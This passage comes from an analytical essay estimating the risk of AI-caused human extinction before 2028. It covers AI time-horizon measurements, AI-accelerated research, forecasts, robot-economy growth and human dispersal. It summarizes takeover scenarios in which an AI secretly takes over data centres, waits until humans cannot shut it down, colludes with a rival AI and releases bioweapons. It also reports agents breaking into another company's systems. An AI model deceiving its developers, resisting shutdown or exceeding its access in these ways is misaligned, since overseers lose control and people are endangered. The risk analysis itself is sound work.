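| 40 hours at 50% success (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 640 hours, or 16 working weeks | 195 hours, or about 5 working weeks |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 99 hours, or about 2.5 working weeks | 22 hours, or just under 3 working days |

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 640 hours would become about 870, or five months of work.

These numbers are large, but they fall short of what the AI Futures Project thought necessary. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that an automated coder would need a horizon of about one year at 80% success. If a working year is 2,000 hours and the horizon doubles every four months from the Mythos result, it would reach one year in the middle of 2029. By that standard, the trend doesn't reach even the lowest of the five thresholds by the end of 2027.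 An earlier date would require the doubling time to shrink or a shorter horizon to be enough.

Kokotajlo's estimate had been three years until Opus 4.6 impressed him. By August, he and his colleagues thought it unclear what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They also reported strong disagreement about how much the trend should speed up as AI improves. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

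### Why a long horizon is not AGI

An AI that can complete sixteen-week projects but fails at half of them would not be much use as an employee on work that nobody checks. Its horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the alarm over the Mythos result partly on these grounds, pointing out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. By the formula above, if Mythos has horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, and the same curve holds further out, its horizon at 95% is roughly half an hour at most. A takeover attempt would involve many steps, and humans might notice a single failure.

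The measurements are also noisy. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings. The uncertainty about one model is therefore as large as fifteen months of progress at the recent rate. Lee explains that METR can find a model's limit only if some tasks are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the collection. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours. The November version includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than that.

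Most of the tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin lists differences that METR itself acknowledged. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No other agents cooperate or compete with the system, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Marcus adds that the tasks cover only software. A system that can write programs can't necessarily run a laboratory, persuade officials or keep a power station working.

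METR has tried to test models on tasks closer to research. For the November version, it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An earlier experiment used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost them about $2,500 in labour. METR let six AI models start from a recent record and spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the best model, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. That is a real improvement to a heavily optimised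 program, but a person could have achieved it for under $4,000. Newer models may do better.

The gap between estimates based on test scores and AI's performance on real work is widest in data from inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person only about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that use general test scores to extend METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

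Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a company's tasks are familiar to the specialists who work there. Naam says that such a specialist might be up to ten times faster, which leaves at least a factor of three unexplained. He acknowledges that exponential growth can close a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. But closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate, and only 13 months remain before the end of 2027. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

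### When AI builds better AI

Everything so far assumes steady growth. Recursive self-improvement could make growth accelerate if each round of improvement helps research more than using up the easy discoveries slows it down.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a simple model of AI progress in which a system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas for improving the software. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Quadrupling labour without adding computing power would then only double the speed.

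This gives the condition for a self-sustaining loop. Suppose each doubling in software efficiency multiplies effective research labour by *f*, because the AI is more helpful, and multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by *g*, because easy ideas run out. With fixed computing power, each doubling takes *g*/√*f* times as long as the one before. If √*f* is larger than *g*, progress accelerates without any more people or chips. If it is smaller, progress slows, even though AI is still doing useful research.

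Small differences in *f* and *g* greatly change how long the doublings take. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and *g* is 1.5. If *f* is 4, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and four doublings take 11 months. Four doublings take more than 17 months if *f* is 2, because each takes about 6% longer than the last. Nobody has published a measurement of *f* and *g* precise enough to distinguish these cases. A growing supply of chips makes acceleration easier in both cases.

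The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that the loop can sustain itself. In *Will AI kill us all* (2026), he accepts that AI can improve parts of the machinery that produces it. He mentions AlphaEvolve, which has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying language model. But he compares this to trying to build a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where chemists can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what measurable objective could have led an optimising program from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. For the foreseeable future, he expects humans to make the major improvements that require new ideas.

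Klainerman's comparison counts against predictions that AI will soon carry on research without people, but it matters less for the next year. People can keep supplying the ideas while AI speeds up the rest of the work, which could by itself shorten the time to a dangerous system. Klainerman would also need to show that superintelligence requires a discovery on the scale of relativity. It might require only many ordinary improvements of the kind AI already helps to find.

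### How much faster research has become

Until November, evidence about this loop came mostly from the companies' own accounts. Anthropic reported in September that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. METR, an outside organization, then examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

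METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the change. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but described that share as very uncertain. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on these figures the use of AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

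Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling, plausibly caused by AI, of the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. The company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company already has. METR had also examined the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

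Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers for capability to grow twice as fast as before. If software supplied half of the earlier growth and computing power supplied the rest, software has to improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Software progress in her model grows with the square root of effective labour, so this requires roughly four to nine times as much labour. She raises the figure to about ten to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's employees gave an average of about 12 in informal polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

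The pace of AI in general may not have doubled. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it.

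OpenAI's figures look more modest. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the industry's rate since late 2024, which the research group Epoch AI, the creator of the original index, puts at 14 points a year.

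Cotra's number can also be checked against an OpenAI survey, which asked 101 of the company's research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents are worth as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That figure may be too low, because people may dislike the thought of losing colleagues and OpenAI may use AI less effectively than Anthropic, but it is still far below 10.

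The redactions make this conflict hard to resolve. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He may be right, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than they would with a normal scientific report.

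In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

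AI agents' success rates differ widely by type of work. According to iXBT, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of requests involving code that runs finished models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of them. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. METR understood that AI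 at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that researchers there saw "signs of life".

In the autumn of 2026, AI helped AI researchers a great deal but could not replace them. This is good evidence against an automated researcher existing in December 2026, but weaker evidence about December 2027, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

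### Forecasts and their definitions

The METR assessment abruptly changed some forecasts. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the shortest timelines of anyone in the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, he and his co-authors all predicted it would probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | When made |
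|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target: March 2028 | September 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI better than strong professionals in every desk job | Median: 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
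| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median: 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The definitions explain only part of the twenty-year gap. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher years before a cheap commercial system outperformed strong professionals in every desk job, and the Institute's question also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI exists. Even so, someone who expects automated researchers in 2027 and AGI in 2050 has to believe that AI better than the best human researchers would need more than two decades to learn the remaining office jobs.

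The panel's distribution supports the timing argument more strongly than its median does. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and a much lower chance by the end of 2027.

However, the panel's forecasts have been too slow on one question that can already be partly checked. In the same survey, experts predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Naam's comparison implies that estimates based on METR's chart have already reached about nine hours, 33 times his 16 minutes. These estimates are uncertain, and Naam thinks they exaggerate what AI can do at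 work, but they use the same kind of measurement the experts were asked to predict.

The AI Futures Project has a mixed record too. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the group later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. After METR's assessment, the group calculated that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group's new forecast gives more weight to this acceleration than to the slower measured progress, and relies heavily on one company's redacted data.

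Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which extends Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Curves of this kind often flatten before they reach 100%, because the easiest work is automated first. OpenAI's low success rates on certain kinds of code suggest where this one could flatten.

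### What could slow progress before 2028

METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Before accounting for automated research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in the computing power used for training and in the number of researchers.

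The cost of agents could also limit progress. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. At that rate, daily use would pass $1 million per researcher within thirteen months. That growth can't continue, and agents also compete for chips with the experiments they are supposed to speed up. These limits would matter even if they only slowed progress. In Cotra's model, research speed rises only with the square root of labour, so a shortage of computing power for experiments would waste much of what extra agents could do.

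People could also choose to slow down, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 did not hold back new flagship models for long. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press, and it then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google released a model called Neon at around the same time, as Mowshowitz recorded.

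Two weeks is less than 4% of the time left before 2028. If a dangerous system would otherwise appear in July 2027, a pause would have to last about six months to delay it past the end of 2027, and every company close behind would have to pause too.

The chances of such an agreement are hard to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for companies to slow the improvement of their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR still measured a doubled pace at Anthropic in October. Amodei has since published a second essay with five proposals for legislation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. To affect the risk by the end of 2027, a law proposed in December 2026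 would have to pass and start binding the companies within a year. An accident, or a company's announcement that its AI no longer needed human researchers, could make governments act faster.

### How much of the timing argument survives

It is no longer reasonable to treat advanced AI before 2028 as practically impossible. A respected group of forecasters expects an automated researcher in 2027, and the best outside assessment found that AI is already speeding up at least one leading company. But an automated researcher would not yet be able to overpower humanity, and it would have to arrive early in 2027 to leave time to develop a system that could.

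As a rough illustration, if there is a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, with every month equally likely, there is a 25% chance that it arrives in the first half of the year. Any later would be too late if it needs at least six months to produce AI past the point of no return. If there is then a one-in-four chance that progress is fast enough, the chance of such AI by the end of 2027 is about 6%. With the same timing assumptions, a sceptic who gives a 5% chance of the researcher arriving in 2027 and a one-in-ten chance of fast enough progress gets 0.25%.

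These inputs are guesses, and a longer delay between the two thresholds would lower both results. With either set, the timing argument reduces the risk by a factor of between 16 and 400, but Grilo's estimate requires a far larger reduction. To keep the total risk at one in ten million, the chance that such a system kills everyone before the deadline must be no more than one in 25,000 using the sceptic's numbers, or about one in 600,000 using the other set.

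## How long extinction would take after advanced AI arrived

Someone can expect superintelligence in 2027 and still expect humanity to be alive at the end of that year, because any extinction it caused would take time.

Suppose advanced AI has a 26% chance of arriving between December 2026 and December 2027, spread evenly at 2% a month. If extinction would take six months to follow, AI would have to arrive in the first seven months to cause it before the end of 2027, and the chance of that is 14%. If extinction would take twelve months, AI would have to arrive in December 2026, and the chance is 2%. If it would take two years, the chance is zero, even if AI is certain to kill everyone eventually.

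An even spread probably gives the early months too much weight, because AI is speeding up AI research. If the monthly chance of arrival instead rises steadily, making arrival in December 2027 thirteen times as likely as in December 2026, a six-month lag leaves 8% and a twelve-month lag leaves about 0.3%.

Nobody knows how long the lag would be, though, and the risk depends mostly on the chance that it is very short. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within three months of arriving, and that otherwise it does not do so before the end of 2027. With the even spread, AI has a 20% chance of arriving early enough, so the risk is 0.2%, or one in 500. For the risk to be as low as Grilo's one in ten million, the 1% would have to be one in two million.

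The length of the lag also depends on when we start counting. Scott Alexander's point of no return requires an AI that could survive without people. Such an AI would already have done much of the physical preparation, so the lag would be shorter but would start later. The 6% chance of AI passing that point by the end of 2027 was based on an automated researcher arriving in the first half of the year, followed by six months of further progress. That chance falls to about 3% if killing everyone takes another three months, and to zero if it takes another six. Starting at superintelligence, as the rest of this comparison does, makes it easier to avoid counting a delay twice.

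### Two scenarios with dates

A superintelligent AI might first make itself more capable. It would need access to computers, money and people who trust it or obey it, and then it would have to make weapons or build robots and factories. It would then attack, and the last survivors, some in bunkers or on remote islands, would die after that.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for all of this in the version of its scenario that ends in disaster. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes a faster scenario, which he calls his worst nightmare, not a prediction.

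| Stage | *AI 2027* | Clymer |
|---|---|---|
| Further capability gains | Superhuman coder in March 2027, superintelligence in December 2027 | Late 2025 to early 2026: AI goes from 10 to 100 times the speed of human experts |
| Access and resources | From late 2027: AI advises senior officials, then controls its developer's computers | From March 2026: AI secretly controls its developer's data centres, then spreads abroad |
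| Physical preparation | 2028 to early 2030: factories and robots | Spring 2026: laboratories, pathogens and hidden bases |
| The attack | Mid-2030 | Mid-2026 |
| The last survivors | Drones kill them soon after the attack | 3% of people are alive in January 2027, and the AI lets them live |

In *AI 2027*, humanity is still alive at the end of 2027, and AI wipes it out about thirty months after superintelligence arrives. With that lag, extinction by the end of 2027 would have required superintelligence by the middle of 2025.

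In *AI 2027*, much of the wait is deliberate. In December 2027 the AI could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans could probably still "pull the plug", so it chooses to be useful to the government instead. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where the authorities waive most rules, and by the end of that year the factories there produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then secretly agree to merge into one successor. With no rival left, the successor can keep waiting, because gaining more power makes it more certain to succeed. A summary on the scenario's website gives the same order of events, with the AI releasing its bioweapon once it has enough robots.

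Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the capability gains they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, but they gave no such range for the later years. Dividing thirty months by five anyway gives six months, which would be short enough for extinction to happen before the end of 2027 if superintelligence arrived in the first half of that year.

In Clymer's story, 97% of people die within about ten months after the AI secretly turns against its developer. (The timing is unclear because he dates the start of a war to July 2026 but the release of the pathogens, two weeks into that war, to June.) The surviving 3% would be more than 240 million people at today's population. The AI still needs human workers until 2031, when robots outnumber them. It could then kill everyone, but a trace of morality from its original training leads it to keep the survivors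 under glass domes. If the AI turned against its developer in December 2026 and events moved as quickly, those 240 million people would still be alive in October 2027. To cause extinction by the end of 2027, the AI would have to find and kill them all within two or three months, while it still depended on some of them.

Neither scenario is evidence about how long extinction would take, since the writers could choose any dates they liked. The scenarios are still informative because people who take the danger very seriously tried to work out each step, and none of them got from superintelligence to extinction in under a year. But they may have chosen slow routes because readers would find them easier to believe. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say their story, if anything, underestimates how persuasive a superintelligence would be. Clymer admits that his guesses about what a superintelligence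 would do are probably "wildly off".

### When AI could do without people

In both scenarios, the AI depends on people until it has enough robots to replace them. AI runs on chips in data centres, and people operate the power stations, replace broken parts, mine the raw materials and run the chip factories. An AI that killed everyone before it had those robots would soon lose power.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls AI *self-sufficient* if it could keep itself running and expanding after every human had died. That would take robots as well as software, and enough mines, factories and power plants for the robots to operate. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published in *Asterisk* magazine, she and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss when this might happen. It seems to her that AI would need to be self-sufficient to carry out the full extinction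 of humanity. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and could come sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Even on Cotra's forecast, the chance must be much lower at the beginning of the decade than at the end, because the robots and factories it would need don't exist yet. The chance in the next thirteen months is therefore below the roughly 5% that would come from spreading a 50% chance evenly over the decade.

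Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. As Cotra understands it, companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects they are not very useful mainly because their control software is poor. If so, a more capable AI could make the existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory.

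Even if Cotra is right about the software, there are too few robots. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, human or robotic. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would take about seven years to make the first million and ten years to make ten million. In the *AI 2027* scenario, production reaches a million robots a month a year after superintelligence, 1,200 times the rate assumed here for this year.

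Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on unwritten experience with particular machines. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on that experience, and that AI may become much better at learning unfamiliar work by trial and error. Both could well happen within ten years, but they would have to happen almost immediately to matter before 2028.

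However, an AI would not have to be fully self-sufficient on the day of the attack. Existing chips last for years, so it could do without new ones for a while. It would need electricity and repairs from the first day, but it could force some people to provide them. Lee thinks AI might be able to run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he estimates this would require tens of millions of people. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could eventually be enough if machines did the rest, and she points out that a small group of coerced or willing helpers would then make a takeover much easier.

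This shortens the time to a takeover much more than the time to extinction, because an AI that needs human helpers, even just a thousand, has to keep them alive.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

People who expect an "industrial explosion" think AI would build what it needs much faster than past industrial growth suggests. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without human help, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They discuss the case that the physical economy could double every week, and how natural resources might limit its growth.

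AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a more conservative estimate: if machines did all the work, physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. The estimate is based on the US government's tables of what every industry buys from every other. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* presents the same result and describes it as holding even under heavy regulation. The *AI 2027* team also estimated a doubling time of about a year for the early robot economy, and noted that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

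A robot economy that doubled every year would transform the world within a decade, but it would grow too slowly to cause extinction by the end of 2027. If it started in June 2027, it would not double before the deadline. By contrast, weekly doubling would multiply the original stock by a billion in seven months, after about thirty doublings. But growth would reach that speed only late in the process, which begins with human workers following instructions.

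An AI might skip the slow stages. Cotra says superintelligent systems might become self-sufficient without millions of robots by directing laboratory work to create tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. She finds it hard to show that the chance of this is very low. Lee thinks AI would probably find a way eventually, but that it could take decades.

Much of this disagreement is about experiments. A superintelligence might do a year's thinking in an afternoon, but cells still take time to grow. In Clymer's story, waiting for experiments is the AI's biggest bottleneck, even though it replaces many of them with computer simulations. It takes four months to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Clymer notes that researchers in 2024 thought this was at least a decade away, so he assumes AI makes the work about thirty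 times faster. Nobody has shown that simulation can replace experiments to that extent in an unfamiliar area of biology, but very short lags remain possible mainly because nobody has ruled it out.

### Whether the world adopts AI slowly

Another argument for a long lag comes from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". They think AI has to spread as earlier technologies did. After an invention works in the laboratory, companies have to turn it into reliable products and customers have to reorganise their work around it. Regulators and insurers may want evidence that it is safe. A more capable model shortens only some of these steps.

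In his conversation with Cotra, Lee recalls seeing small delivery robots on a university campus six years earlier and concluding that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common, even though he knows of no major technical breakthrough that they needed. He also says that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that the company will still need years to replace most taxis.

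Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, replies that strong incentives could remove some of the obstacles. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* exist to bypass ordinary rules, and both profit and competition between the United States and China would encourage governments to create them. A superintelligent AI could also speed up its own adoption by designing the products, retraining the staff and handling the paperwork. This is a good reason to doubt that the process must take decades, but a weaker reason to expect it to take months. Even the zones in *AI 2027* need about two years to fill with robots.

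*AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Over a century, that objection could well defeat Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Over the thirteen months to the end of 2027, however, the gradual start it concedes is what matters, because a technology that starts slowly and transforms everything in the 2030s won't have done so by then.

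A bigger gap in the slow-adoption argument is that it concerns people choosing to use AI, and a hostile AI might act without their permission. The AI in Clymer's story earns money from remote jobs and financial trades, then uses it to set up biotechnology companies whose employees think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had chosen to deploy them there. Slow adoption is strong evidence that robots will not be running the economy by the end of 2027, but much weaker evidence that an AI could not secretly rent a laboratory.

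### What happens to the defences in the meantime

A long lag would also give people time to protect themselves. In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly change. He argues that if one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install air filters and virus sensors in people's buildings by then. He thinks cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immunity could together make airborne diseases 10 to 20 times less transmissible.

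Imperfect defences could still help. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose from an attack that partly fails, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it. A reply on LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, points out that the defensive technology in this scenario would also come from AI. Since the best AIs are all on the same side, they could fail to produce defences that would stop them, or produce bad ones. Buterin's argument therefore works only if at least one capable AI has not joined the conspiracy.

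He also concedes that many of these measures could not realistically be deployed quickly. An attacker in 2027 would face roughly the defences that exist now. A long lag makes extinction by the end of 2027 less likely because it uses up the available time, but people would have had very little time to prepare for an attack that came that soon.

### An attacker that does not wait

All the reasons for an AI to wait assume that it wants to survive. An AI might care more about killing people than about its own survival, or might wrongly believe that it could survive without them. It might also think that waiting was more dangerous than attacking. The AI in Clymer's story attacks when it does because rival AIs are becoming stronger. At the rate companies released new models in the autumn of 2026, a hostile AI might have only a few months before its developer replaced it.

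People who wanted to destroy humanity would not need to wait for robots. They might not need superintelligence either, in which case the time to extinction would run from when they got hold of a sufficiently capable AI. In *AI 2027*, the government believes in July 2027 that terrorists who obtained a cheap version of the leading model would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. That is five months before superintelligence arrives in the scenario and three years before AI kills everyone.

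These cases are the most serious objection to relying on the lag. Such an attacker's physical preparation consists of making and releasing a weapon, which takes the AI in Clymer's scenario a few months. If a system that capable appeared in early 2027, it could attack by that summer.

But an attacker that doesn't prepare for a world without people will have trouble killing the last survivors. In *AI 2027*, drones hunt down the preppers and submarine crews who survive the bioweapon, and the AI has robots and power stations to keep the drones flying. An AI that attacked before it had these would start to lose electricity, spare parts and communications as the people who supplied them died. A commenter on Clymer's story doubted that the surviving 3% could keep enough industry going for the AI to function. A terrorist group would be even less able to search the whole planet for survivors, and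 its own members would also have to die for humanity to go extinct.

The weapon would therefore have to reach everyone by itself, or start something that kept killing without help, such as the destruction of the world's crops. Starvation and ecological collapse take time, and everyone would have to be dead by the end of 2027. If an attack came in September 2027, anyone in a sealed shelter with four months of food, water and clean air would still be alive on 31 December, even if they had no chance of surviving 2028.

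## Whether any means could kill every human

Humans are so numerous, and live in so many different places, that even a very capable attacker may have no way to kill them all. This argument relies heavily on the many ordinary communities that would be hard to reach. People in a sealed shelter with four months of supplies would also be hard to reach, but they are a special case.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

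A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, gives this example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

Suppose each of *N* people has the same small chance *s* of surviving a disaster, and one person's survival doesn't affect another's. The chance that nobody survives is

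P(no survivors) = (1 − s)^N ≈ e^(−sN)

With eight billion people, the chance that everyone dies reaches one half only when each person's chance of surviving, *s*, falls to about 1 in 12 billion. If *s* were one in a million, about 8,000 people would probably survive.

People tend to survive or die in groups, because neighbours share food and infections. Suppose 1,000 communities cut themselves off before a disaster reaches them, and each has a 1% chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is about 1 in 23,000. If their survival depends on the same thing, such as whether the attacker can search the whole planet, the chance could be as high as 99%. The average death rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk of extinction, which depends on whether a single cause can reach every refuge.

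Some refuges already exist. About a thousand people spend each winter at research stations in Antarctica, and some of those stations have no visitors for six months or more. Tristan da Cunha, an inhabited island in the South Atlantic, has no airport and is about a week by ship from Cape Town. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction as a separate claim from catastrophe, partly because people are so dispersed. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody intervenes successfully and why no group survives or adapts.

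Stored food would also keep people alive. If every harvest failed when the world had enough food to feed everyone for four months, that food could feed about 2.5 billion people for thirteen months, provided they could get to it. A total failure of farming could therefore kill billions of people by the end of 2027, but probably not everyone.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The smallest viable population matters for humanity's long-term future but not for this question, because humans would not be extinct at the end of 2027 if even one person were alive on 31 December. For the same reason, something that made everyone infertile in 2027 would not cause extinction that year. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the loss of the ability to reproduce from completed extinction, which might follow a century later.

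### How RAND tested the idea

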